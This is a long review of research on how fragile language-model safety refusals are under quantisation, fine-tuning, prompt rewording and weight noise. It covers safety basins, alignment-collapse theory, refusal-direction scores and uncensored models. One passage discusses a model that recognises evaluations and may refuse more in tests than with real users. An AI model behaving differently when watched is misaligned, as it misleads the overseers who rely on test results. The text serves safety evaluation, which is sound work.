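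Kaya sent each model 562 harmful requests and supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, so that many answers were close to the boundary between complying and refusing. Two of the models, rerun with their original weights on 100 requests, produced identical text every time. Switching to 8-bit copies, which predict ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals, changed the label on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of requests. But the overall rate of harmful answers moved by only 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points, which chance could explain.

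Sampling didn't cause these flips, although the judge may have caused some of them. They went in both directions about equally often, so the copies were no less safe on average. A flip count shows that many answers are near the boundary, but a tester needs the change in the overall rate to know whether safety has fallen. Kaya therefore reports each 4-bit result as a change in the rate, next to the same figure for the 8-bit copy. Testers could likewise use a nearly lossless copy as a control when counting flips after fine-tuning.

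### How close a weak refusal is to a change of answer

Whether a margin is small depends on the size of the disturbance. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) gives a formula for this in reward models, which score answers so that training can favour the better ones. If the scores of two answers differ by a margin m, and quantisation adds a random error with standard deviation σ to that margin, the model's preference flips with probability

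Φ(−|m|/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is 31% for a margin of half σ, 16% for σ, 2.3% for twice σ and 0.1% for three times σ. In 30 combinations of reward model and quantisation method, 88.9% to 100% of the flips occurred at margins below twice σ.

*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model that chooses between fixed options. The original model gave its top option a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of questions, and those questions accounted for 86% to 100% of the changed answers in four compressed versions. In the version with the 86% figure, answers below 0.7 were still about 30 times as likely to change as the rest. Even among the 18,125 answers to which the original gave a probability of at least 0.9, 11 changed in that version.

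For refusals, Kaya cites Razan and Shivam (2026), who compared random weight noise with real 4-bit rounding errors. The rounding errors broke the refusals that were weakest in the original model, but they broke more of them than expected from the random noise.

This evidence supports the premise that weak refusals are easier to change. It also shows that each prompt's margin matters, because the formula uses that margin and the size of the disturbance, but not the standard deviation of the margins across prompts.

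### Rewording and mistakes in safety classifiers

Small changes of wording have a similar effect on multiple-choice answers. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) made light and heavy edits to French questions that six models had answered correctly. In every model, answers changed most often in the quarter of questions with the smallest margins between the top two options, and heavier edits changed more answers.

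The most detailed evidence related to safety comes from models that classify content. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) asked seven vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to label inputs as safe or unsafe. They wrote 15 versions of the instruction, all requiring the label as the first token, and recorded the probability of "unsafe" under each. They used two benchmarks, UnsafeBench (2,037 images) and HoliSafe-Bench (4,031 image-text combinations), giving 14 model-benchmark pairs.

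The standard deviation of an input's 15 probabilities averaged 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the pair. Weng and colleagues sorted the inputs by this standard deviation and compared the least variable tenth with the most variable tenth. The table gives the share of wrong labels, averaged over the 15 wordings.

| Model | UnsafeBench, least variable | UnsafeBench, most variable | HoliSafe-Bench, least variable | HoliSafe-Bench, most variable |
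|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 24.5% | 50.1% | 15.1% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 16.6% | 45.8% | 14.6% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 16.2% | 43.9% | 16.6% | 47.8% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 19.2% | 48.5% | 13.0% | 52.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17.2% | 47.8% | 29.5% | 47.6% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 28.1% | 47.7% | 31.9% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 33.1% | 46.4% | 39.8% | 48.1% |

The most variable inputs had more mistakes in all 14 pairs, with error rates close to the 50% expected from guessing. The pattern also held within each of three groups of five similar instructions, so differences in the permitted output format do not explain it.

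Some of this result follows from arithmetic. If six of the 15 wordings give one label and nine give the other, either six or nine labels must be wrong, so the error rate is at least 40%. Among the most variable inputs, the minority label made up 34% to 41% of labels on average, so the average error rate had to be at least that high.

The majority label's error rate is a fairer comparison. If, within each group, the majority label was wrong equally often at every level of disagreement, the published figures imply error rates of about 31% to 62% for the most variable inputs and 13% to 37% for the least variable. The implied rate is higher for the most variable inputs in all 14 pairs, so variability gives some information about errors beyond those that disagreement guarantees.

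The standard deviation was not the best warning sign of mistakes, however. Weng and colleagues compared three ways to choose which inputs a classifier should decline to label: the standard deviation, the entropy of the average probability (which is highest when that average is 0.5), and the margin under a single instruction. Entropy gave the lowest error on the remaining inputs in 7 to 11 of the 14 pairs, depending on how many inputs the classifier kept. The standard deviation did not rank first alone on any of their ten summary measures.

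### What carries over from classifying to refusing

A refusal also begins with a choice between competing tokens, so the link between small margins and changed labels should apply to refusals too, as should the advice to look at the margin before the spread. The link between variability and mistakes applies less well. Safety classifiers receive both safe and unsafe inputs, and either label can be wrong. For a set of harmful requests, the right answer is always a refusal, so the error rate is the compliance rate. If the model complies with all 15 wordings of a request, that request has no spread and an error rate of 100%. Even for the classifiers, 13% to 40% of the labels on the least variable inputs were wrong.

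Weng and colleagues reworded the instruction and left the image or text unchanged, whereas tests of refusal reword the request itself, which can change what the user is asking for. A model may also recognise that a request is harmful and still comply, as the frozen probes showed. Weng and colleagues limit their findings to first-token labels and do not claim that variability causes the mistakes.

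Heverin's rewording tests did not include refusal margins, so they cannot show whether the weakest refusals were the ones that failed. A direct test would record the margin on each request's original wording, then check whether the margin predicts which requests flip under new wordings better than repeated runs of the original wording do.

### VISAGE: safety under random weight changes

The step from prompts to weights needs separate evidence. An early attempt to measure how well safety withstands changes in the weights comes from Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They calculate their VISAGE score as follows:

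1. Draw a random direction in the space of all weights, and scale it in each layer to the size of that layer's weights.
2. Add α times this direction to the weights, for values of α between −0.5 and 0.5. At 0.5, the change is half as large as the weights themselves.
3. Send 80 harmful requests to each changed model and record the attack success rate (ASR).
4. Average the safety margin, 100 − ASR, over all the changed models whose ASR is below 100.
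5. Repeat this for three random directions and take the mean.

If seven changed models have ASRs of 100, 40, 0, 0, 0, 20 and 100, the score excludes the first and last. The other five have safety margins of 60, 100, 100, 100 and 80, so the score for that direction is their average, 88.

In four open models, Peng and colleagues found that safety barely changed for small values of α and then collapsed almost at once, while general ability declined gradually. They call the safe region a safety basin. Because the score leaves out models with an ASR of 100, a basin with vertical sides would score 100 whether it was narrow or wide. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and suggest measuring width separately in future work.

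The test of whether the score predicts damage from fine-tuning covered only two models. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on 520 requests after fine-tuning on different numbers of harmful examples.

| Model | VISAGE | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85.32 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 73.26 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

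Llama 2 has the higher VISAGE score and stayed safer by at most 4 points, but both models lost nearly all their safety. The original ASRs rank the two models in the same order, so the comparison cannot show that VISAGE adds anything to an ordinary safety test. Llama 3 8B, which Peng and colleagues did not fine-tune, would have been a better test case because it had a higher VISAGE score than Llama 2 even though it complied with two of the 520 requests and Llama 2 complied with only one.

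The score also depends on the system prompt. Removing the default system prompt lowered an early Mistral 7B model's score from 74.11 to 20.78, although the weights were the same.

Later studies use VISAGE mainly to assess models during or after training. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare methods that aim to preserve safety. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) computes VISAGE by averaging over 100 random directions and defines a model's drift as its original score minus its current score. Neither paper uses VISAGE to test whether a model's score before fine-tuning predicts how fine-tuning will affect it.

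### Why random directions can mislead

*AsFT* (2025) reports that a model stays safe under much larger weight changes along the direction that separates an unaligned model from its safety-trained version than along a harmful direction. The basin is therefore narrow in some directions and wide in others. An average over random directions mostly reflects the wide ones, but fine-tuning does not move the weights at random.

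For example, in Kaya's main experiment, the 4-bit copy of Qwen 2.5 3B gave harmful answers to 24.2% of requests when a compliant opening was in place, up from 18.0% for the original. The 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts without such an opening, down from 45.0% for the original. But it also refused more of the benign requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

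Kaya then replaced the real rounding errors with random errors of the same size. Individual random errors moved the rates by up to several points in either direction, but their average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed their effect, and scaling the errors changed the effect almost in proportion. The pattern of the errors therefore mattered as well as their size. A tester who averaged over random changes would have predicted almost no effect for either model.

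### The curvature account of alignment collapse

Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions often weakens a model's refusals. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to explain why such harmless data can damage safety. The effect is surprising if only a few directions in weight space matter for safety, because training on an unrelated task should then nearly always miss them. A random direction among n weights has on average only d/n of its squared length in any fixed set of d directions, which is one millionth for 1,000 sensitive directions and a billion weights.

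Their explanation uses the Fisher information matrix F, which describes how strongly the model's answer probabilities react to weight changes in each direction. For a small weight change Δθ, the average fall in the log-probability of the ideal safe answers is about

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ.

The argument then requires three conditions, which Springer and colleagues together call the Alignment Instability Condition. Sensitivity must be concentrated in a few directions of F, the first fine-tuning step must be nearly at right angles to those directions, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss must turn later steps towards them.

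If g is the fine-tuning gradient at the start and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, the weights after a short training time t have moved by about

−t g + (t²/2) H g.

The term −t g has almost no component in the sensitive directions, so the early movement there comes from the second term and grows with t². If γ is the strength of this turning, weighted by sensitivity, the relevant movement is about γt²/2. The loss of safety is half the square of the movement:

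½ (γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8.

Under the fourth-power law, doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16 and tripling it multiplies the damage by 81, so a failure can look sudden even though the curve is smooth.

The law rests on strong assumptions. The main version of the proof requires the original model to already give exactly the ideal safe answers, although Springer and colleagues show that weaker conditions are enough. Training must follow the gradient in very small steps, the functions must be smooth, and the result holds only early in training. The law gives a lower bound that becomes informative only after a short delay. If the first step has a small component ε in the sensitive directions, the guaranteed movement is γt²/2 − εt, which is negative until t exceeds 2ε/γ. The law also concerns log-probabilities, and a refusal can lose a lot of probability before its label changes.

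### How well the curvature account has held up

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the argument on Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B. To check whether sensitivity is concentrated, they estimated F from 100 safe answers after compressing each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers. They found that a few directions dominated, but some concentration is unavoidable because 100 gradients can span at most 100 directions.

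They also fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score, ΔWᵀ F ΔW, from each compressed weight change ΔW. When they trained all the weights, the score was generally higher for the datasets that made models more harmful, including some that looked innocuous, such as bad medical advice. One of those datasets, a selection of 100 ordinary instructions, did not have a clearly higher score. With LoRA, the score was not related to harmfulness in the same way.

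The overlap score requires the weight change, so a tester can calculate it only after fine-tuning the model. It also leaves out the turning term H g, which Springer and colleagues found required too much computation. Their experiments therefore support the idea that some directions matter more than others, but do not directly test the fourth-power law.

### Whether spread across prompts predicts fine-tuning damage

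Neither VISAGE nor the curvature account shows whether high variability means brittle safety, because both average over prompts. VISAGE uses the overall ASR at each weight change. In the curvature account, F is the average of the matrices for each prompt, so two prompts with sensitivities of 4 and 4 contribute the same as two with sensitivities of 1 and 7.

A partial mathematical link does exist. The sum of the diagonal entries of F is the mean squared length of the gradients of the log-probabilities of the model's own answers. Any mean square equals the squared mean plus the variance, so

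sum of diagonal = (mean length)² × (1 + CV²),

where CV is the coefficient of variation of the gradient lengths. If two models have the same mean length, the one with more spread is more sensitive on average, and Springer and colleagues show that the expected damage from a small random step is proportional to this sum. But the mean usually differs too. Gradients of length 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.40 have a mean square of 0.04, while four gradients of length 0.40 have no spread and a mean square of 0.16. The uniform set is four times as sensitive.

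Fine-tuning experiments also cast doubt on whether high variability means brittle safety. Quantisation broke the weakest refusals first, but in the study by Cao and colleagues, most of the requests that fine-tuned models began to answer had not looked borderline beforehand, perhaps because fine-tuning changes a model's response to some requests much more than to others. Compliance also varied with the random seed, and no score of the original model could have predicted that variation.

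High variability may also result from damage to a model's safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that the toxicity of a Mistral model's answers became more variable during fine-tuning. This does not mean that variability before fine-tuning would have predicted the damage.

The pattern of losses across prompts can change very little during fine-tuning. When Bach and colleagues compared six models before and after fine-tuning, the losses on 330 harmful examples had correlations of 0.77 to 0.995. They conclude that the structure behind safe behaviour remains in the weights. However, if every loss fell by the same amount, neither the correlation nor the standard deviation would change. Safety can therefore weaken overall while the pattern across prompts stays stable.

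A rival predictor uses the difference between harmful and benign prompts instead of the spread among harmful ones. *Skin-Deep* (2026) proposes a Geometric Fragility Score, calculated from a model's activations before fine-tuning. The score combines how well the activations separate harmful from benign prompts, how deep in the network this happens, and how the separating directions relate to a known refusal direction. Among the initially safe models, the one with the lowest score also had the lowest harmful compliance after benign fine-tuning on the largest dataset. This result is encouraging, but it concerns one model's rank in a small group.

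A proper test of the fourth premise would need many reference models, each fine-tuned on the same data with several seeds. The number of reference models limits such a test more than the number of prompts does, because each model gives one value of the original spread. Cao and colleagues, for example, started from eight models, which would give eight values to compare.

### Wide spread that is safe and uniform behaviour that is fragile

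If a change to the weights lowers every refusal margin by the same amount, then under greedy decoding the refusals that fail are those whose margins were smaller than that amount. The table compares three invented models. Model D's margins are spread evenly from 6 to 26, model E's are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and model F's are all 5.

| Model | Mean margin | Standard deviation | Refusals lost after a fall of 1 | After a fall of 4 | After a fall of 6 |
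|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 16 | 5.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| E | 5 | 2.9 | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| F | 5 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Model D has the widest spread but keeps all its refusals, because even its weakest refusal has a large margin. Model F has no spread and withstands small changes better than model E, but under larger changes all its refusals fail at once. In this simple case, the smallest margins determine when refusals begin to fail, and the spread determines how gradually the rest follow.

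The same reasoning applies to the safety basins of Peng and colleagues. If each prompt has its own level of weight change at which the model stops refusing it, a sudden rise in the ASR at the basin's edge means that this level varies little between prompts.

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, found both sudden and gradual failures in real models. Without changing the weights, they compressed the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for earlier tokens that the model reuses as it writes. They measured the share of original refusals that turned into compliance. For Gemma 2 9B, this share rose from 0.8% at 3 bits per number to 91.8% at 2 bits. Mixtral 8x7B's refusals weakened gradually at first, then also collapsed at 2 bits.

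Xu and colleagues attribute the sudden collapses to narrow refusal margins in models that concentrate safety in a few parts of the network. Random errors with no preferred direction could flip at most half of the refusals under the formula Φ(−|m|/σ), so the 91.8% figure suggests that the errors pushed most answers the same way. Gemma's ability to predict ordinary text also collapsed at 2 bits, so the damage was not specific to safety.

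Fine-tuning can also break uniform refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a safety-trained version of Llama 3.1 had an ASR of 0%, so its labels on the harmful requests had no variance. Its ASR rose to 67.0% after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions and was 67.9% after 5,000. The original margins may still have differed, but nothing in the labels indicated that the refusals were fragile. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) similarly reports that Llama 3 8B, which is safe under standard conditions, becomes less safe when it is quantised or when noise is added to its weights or activations.

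### The limit of black-box testing

A black-box test uses only a model's inputs and outputs. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove that no such test can guarantee that a model will stay safe after further training, however many prompts the test includes. Two models can give identical outputs for every prompt and still have different weights, so the same training step can affect them differently.

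They also demonstrated the problem in practice with deliberately fragile versions of two open models. The table gives the share of safe answers to harmful requests from AdvBench, before and after one training step on benign data.

| Model | Before | After Alpaca | After Dolly | After GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary | 97.5% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fragile | 95.4% | 8.5% | 22.3% | 92.3% |
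| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 85.2% | 80.9% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral 7B, fragile | 94.8% | 4.4% | 8.0% | 85.3% |

Before the training step, the fragile Mistral model looked safer than the ordinary one. The failure depended on the training data, since a step on the mathematics problems in GSM8K did much less harm. In a short summary of the work, Bakman and colleagues add that the failure persists over hundreds of training steps. They regard it as an open question whether ordinary training produces such extreme fragility.

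The proof also limits what measures of spread can show. Refusal margins depend only on the prompt and the output probabilities, so two models with identical outputs have the same margins and the same spread, and their input gradients are also identical. Weight gradients and some activations can differ and might provide a warning, but Bakman and colleagues do not test whether any such measure detects the fragile models. The most direct check is to fine-tune a copy of the model on the kind of data expected later, then repeat the safety test.

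### When a model recognises the test

Inferring brittleness from high variability also assumes that test prompts resemble real use, which is doubtful if a model can tell when it is being tested. In its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. This makes it more plausible that the model refuses more often in tests, but does not prove it.

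The effect could be large. Suppose a model complies with 1% of the harmful requests it classifies as tests and 10% of the others. If it classifies 90% of the prompts in a benchmark as tests, but only 20% of similar requests from real users, it will comply with 1.9% of the benchmark prompts and 8.2% of the real requests. Some of the spread between benchmark prompts would then reflect how artificial each one looks rather than how firmly the model refuses that kind of request. Testers can check for this by writing the same harmful requests in the style of a benchmark and in the style of real conversations, then comparing the refusal rates and margins.

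## Ranking fine-tuned models by an internal refusal score

A developer who fine-tunes one safety-trained model many times may want to find the versions that refuse least without collecting and judging answers from all of them. *RAS*, by Huang, Chen and colleagues, proposes the Refusal Alignment Score for this purpose. The score measures, from 0 to 100, how closely a version's activations on harmful requests follow the reference model's refusal direction.

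### How the score works

The calculation has five stages:

1. Compute a refusal direction at every layer of the reference model, using its average activations on 11 harmful and 11 harmless prompts at the last token before the answer.
2. Choose a run of neighbouring layers where the two kinds of prompt differ clearly. Huang and colleagues do this by eye.
3. Run the 11 harmful requests through a model, along with 11 disguised versions that add role play, an academic pretext or coercion. For each kind, average the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the reference directions over prompts and layers. The mean of the two averages is the model's alignment, s.
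4. Set the scale with calibration models, which are other versions of the same reference model whose ASR the tester has already measured.
5. Keep all these settings fixed and score new versions, which takes no written answers and no judge.

The scale depends on the drop d, which is the reference model's alignment minus the other version's. Dividing d by b, the median drop among calibration models with an ASR of at least 80%, gives 1 for a typical model that has largely stopped refusing. A multiplier γ adjusts for how steeply ASR rises with the drop in each family, meaning a reference model and its versions. The score is

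RAS = 100 / (1 + e^(5(γd/b − 0.75))).

| Reference model | Layers | Alignment s | b | γ | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22–30 | 0.238 | 0.378 | 0.971 | 10.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27–29 | 0.009 | 0.141 | 1.269 | 23.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22–26 | 0.242 | 0.331 | 1.000 | 23.6% |

For example, Huang and colleagues removed refusal directions from Llama's weights in 12 steps. After eight steps, the alignment had fallen from 0.2380 to −0.1165, a drop of 0.3545. Dividing this drop by 0.378 gives 0.938, and multiplying by 0.971 gives 0.910. The exponent is 5 × (0.910 − 0.75), or 0.80, so the score is 100 / (1 + e^0.80), or 31. The model after eight steps complied with 81.5% of harmful requests.

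A score of 31 does not mean that the model refuses 31% of requests. Every reference model has a drop of zero and therefore scores 97.7, although the three models' ASRs range from 10.6% to 23.6%. The scores also depend on the constants in the formula. When Huang and colleagues replaced the constant 0.75 with values between 0.4 and 1.1, the scores moved by up to 20 points on average, but the order of the models stayed the same.

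Within one family, the score always rises with the alignment s, so ranking by either gives the same order. A developer who only wants to rank versions of a single reference model can therefore skip the calibration and the ASR tests it requires. Calibration matters when comparing versions of different reference models.

### The test on 18 models

Huang and colleagues tested the score on 18 public models not used for calibration, six from each family. They compared each model's score with the share of harmful requests it did not comply with. The requests came from a separate set called HEx-PHI, and a language model judged the responses. In the table, the Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, and the Spearman correlation compares only the rankings.

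| Models | Pearson | Spearman (95% interval) | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 6 | 0.926 | 0.943 (0.52 to 1.00) | 14 of 15 |
| Gemma, 6 | 0.994 | 0.771 (0.00 to 1.00) | 12 of 15 |
| Qwen, 6 | 0.952 | 0.943 (0.52 to 1.00) | 14 of 15 |
| All 18 | 0.934 | 0.851 (0.64 to 0.94) | 127 of 153 |

The Gemma results show that a high Pearson correlation doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. The correlation can be close to 1 when some models are very safe and others very unsafe, even if the score misorders the models within each group. The interval for Gemma's rank correlation reaches zero, so six models are too few to show that the score ranks this family reliably.

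The choice of models probably made the test easier. Eight of the 18 have "abliterated", "heretic" or "uncensored" in their names, which are labels for models whose makers tried to remove refusals. Of the 153 pairs, 80 match one of these eight with one of the other ten. If the score ordered all 80 correctly, it was right on 47 of the remaining 73 pairs, or 64%, compared with about half for guessing. One Qwen model in the test has the same name as a calibration model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-abliterated-v3, although Huang and colleagues state that the two sets do not overlap.

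Developers usually need to detect smaller differences. When Cao and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune chat models on harmless instructions, compliance with harmful requests rose by a median of 22 percentage points for Alpaca and Dolly and 15 for Code-Alpaca. Training on mathematics or medical questions mostly changed compliance by only a few points. Testing RAS on models like these would show whether it can rank models that nobody deliberately made unsafe.

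Scoring models can be much faster than generating and judging their answers. On one GPU, setting up the score and applying it to five versions of Llama took 15 minutes, compared with 48 minutes for generating and judging answers. The times were 7 minutes and 8.8 hours for Gemma, and 9 minutes and 2.8 hours for Qwen. For a single Llama version, the score saved only 27 seconds out of about nine and a half minutes.

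These times exclude the manual choice of layers and the ASR tests of the reference and calibration models. If testing each of those models takes as long as testing a new version, the full procedure saves time only when ranking at least 11 Llama versions, or at least seven Gemma or Qwen versions.

### Models whose score and behaviour disagree

Some models with similar scores behave very differently. The table shows the scores the formula gives for the published alignments of several models. Huang and colleagues used all of these models as references, for calibration or in the experiment that removed refusal directions.

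| Model | Alignment, direct requests | Alignment, disguised requests | RAS | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama after four removal steps | 0.051 | −0.047 | 67 | 44.8% |
| Llama, Lexi-Uncensored-V2 | 0.064 | −0.057 | 68 | 93.9% |
| Llama, Rupesh2's Uncensored | −0.074 | −0.131 | 35 | 63.3% |
| Gemma reference model | 0.037 | −0.019 | 98 | 23.0% |
| Gemma, opus-reasoning-distill | −0.026 | −0.043 | 86 | 7.6% |
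| Qwen, Orion-zhen's Uncensored | 0.049 | −0.038 | 55 | 97.6% |
| Qwen, abliterated-v3 | −0.052 | −0.127 | 22 | 93.3% |

Lexi has almost the same alignments as Llama after four removal steps, but complies about twice as often. It also scores far above another uncensored Llama model that complies less. Conversely, the Gemma model trained on reasoning examples complies less often than its reference model but scores lower. Among the 18 test models, Aion-RP, a version of Llama, scored much higher than its behaviour justified, like Lexi.

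Huang and colleagues do not identify the causes, but they suggest that the two sets of prompts may differ or that a model may change course while writing its answer. Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour while leaving its refusal direction intact. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, recomputed this direction in public versions of two small models. Its cosine similarity to the original model's direction ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.71 to 0.98 for Qwen3 1.7B. The similarity was only weakly related to how much each version had deteriorated on an average of safety, cyber misuse, excessive refusal and general ability. A coding version of Qwen scored 13 points lower on safety although its direction had barely moved.

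RAS also scores a new version only on harmful requests. A model that refuses everything can therefore score well, and a change that shifts the activations for harmful and harmless prompts equally can look like a loss of refusal.

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) computes a new direction in each model from 16 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, such as questions about building an explosive device or a birdhouse at home. It then calculates the separation, d′, between the two groups of prompts. Across 14 models, those with greater separation tended to comply less (Pearson correlation −0.546), but the rank correlation of −0.423 was not statistically significant.

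The two methods disagree about DarkIdol, an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B. Messenger found a separation of 5.45, close to the reference model's 5.67, although DarkIdol complied with 97% of requests. DarkIdol's published alignments give it a RAS of only 25, which matches its behaviour much better. Fine-tuning may have shifted its activations for all prompts together, which would lower the alignment but preserve the separation. The methods also use different prompts and layers, so this explanation is untested.

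Messenger's weaker correlation may partly reflect a rough measure of behaviour, based on 20 requests and a search for refusal phrases. By this measure, the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B chat model complied 57% of the time, compared with 10.6% in the tests by Huang and colleagues. The internal measurement was also imprecise. When Messenger resampled the 16 pairs, the 95% intervals had a median width of 3.4 standard deviations, almost as large as the 3.5 required to pass.

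### What the average over prompts hides

RAS is an average, so it does not show how much the alignment varies between prompts. Suppose version G of Llama has an alignment of 0.10 on all 11 prompts of each kind, while version H has 0.20 on nine of them and −0.35 on the other two. Both average 0.10 and get a score of 88. But version H's alignment on those two prompts is far below the averages of the uncensored Llama models, and it might comply with both. A developer can detect this by looking at the alignment on each prompt, which the calculation already produces.

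With only 11 prompts of each kind, the score could easily miss a rare weakness. If 5% of harmful requests produced very low alignment, a random sample of 11 would include none of them 57% of the time. Eleven prompts are also too few to give a useful estimate of a low quantile.

Huang and colleagues measured how much the prompts vary by running 200 harmless, 200 harmful and 200 disguised harmful prompts through the Llama reference model. They kept the direction fixed and repeatedly drew smaller samples.

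| Prompts | Mean alignment | Standard deviation between prompts | Standard deviation of an 11-prompt average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.383 | 0.053 | 0.015 |
| Harmful, direct | 0.370 | 0.062 | 0.018 |
| Harmful, disguised | 0.229 | 0.147 | 0.042 |

The disguised requests vary more than twice as much as the direct ones, so a tester needs about five or six times as many of them for an equally precise average. If the errors for the two kinds are independent, the alignment s has a standard error of about 0.023 with 11 prompts of each. An error of that size corresponds to about 7 points of RAS where the Llama curve is steepest. The actual error may be smaller, because the reference model and its versions receive the same prompts and an unusual prompt may affect them all similarly.

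Writing new prompts can change the mean alignment more than drawing a different sample from the same collection. The 11 direct requests in the main test had a mean alignment of 0.283, almost five standard errors below the larger collection's mean of 0.370, with the same model, direction and layers. This difference is too large to be due to chance alone.

The direction itself seems less sensitive to the prompts. Huang and colleagues computed it from five separately written sets of prompts for the Llama reference model. The ten pairs of directions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.939, ranging from 0.888 to 0.974. Using the same prompts to compute the direction and measure the alignment gave a mean s of 0.298, compared with 0.287 for different prompts, so reuse inflated the result only slightly. They did not repeat this test on fine-tuned versions, so it is unknown whether different prompts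 would change the ranking.

Models can also be ranked by comparing whole distributions. In *N-GLARE*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) follow a model's activations through a conversation and calculate the angle at which each step moves away from the region that benign prompts occupy. They then measure how much the distribution of these angles differs between jailbreaks and benign prompts. They report that this ranks more than 40 models in much the same order as ordinary attack tests do, while processing less than 1% as many tokens. The comparison reflects differences in spread as well as in the average, but it still gives a single number, which does not show which prompts the model handles poorly.

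### Three ways of training refusals

RAS assumes that the versions of a model still express refusal in roughly the same way as the reference. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tested how far this depends on the training method. They started from three base models without safety training and trained each in three ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to imitate example answers.
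- Reasoning-augmented SFT (Ra-SFT) adds written reasoning about whether a request is harmful before the answer.
- Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) uses pairs of answers and teaches the model to favour the better one.

The first two methods used the same 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so Nguyen and colleagues gave it a different set of 11,179 prompts. Differences between ORPO and the other methods may therefore come partly from the data.

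The table gives ASRs on two sets of attacks, WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT, and the share of XSTest's benign prompts each model refused. The last column concerns the parts of the network that carry refusal, discussed below.

| Model and training | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, StrongREJECT | Benign prompts refused | Stability of component ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% | 0.75 |
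| Llama 3.1 8B, Ra-SFT | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% | 0.45 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Ra-SFT | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 8B, SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3 8B, Ra-SFT | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% | 0.90 |
| Qwen3 8B, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% | 0.87 |

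ORPO gave the lowest ASR in every case, though for Qwen its lead over Ra-SFT on StrongREJECT was within the margin of error. *Objective Matters* (2026) offers some support from a different setting, where researchers fine-tuned an already safe Llama model on mathematics problems. After a small amount of training, all the methods had similar ASRs under a jailbreak. With more training, the ASR rose steeply for SFT and stayed lowest for ORPO.

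Nguyen and colleagues computed refusal directions from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and resampled the prompts 64 times. The resampled directions had cosine similarities above 0.9, except in the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen models, where they were 0.7 to 0.8. These results and those from Huang and colleagues' five prompt sets are good evidence that a direction computed at a suitable layer does not depend much on the exact prompts.

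The training method changed the direction more. In all three models, the SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to the Ra-SFT direction. A Ra-SFT model could therefore refuse firmly and still get a low RAS if the reference model was trained with SFT. The difference may arise partly because the Gemma and Qwen models trained with Ra-SFT write their reasoning before the answer.

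### Components and weaknesses

Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching to find which attention heads and MLPs carry refusal. Attention heads move information between tokens, while MLPs process each token separately. The researchers replaced one component's activation on a harmful prompt with its activation on a harmless one, then measured how much this changed the balance between refusal and compliance words.

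In Llama trained with SFT, the strongest component was an attention head in layer 30 that worked against refusal. With Ra-SFT it was an MLP in layer 31, and with ORPO the effect was spread over several MLPs. MLPs dominated in Qwen under all three methods. In Gemma trained with SFT or ORPO, many components had effects of similar size.

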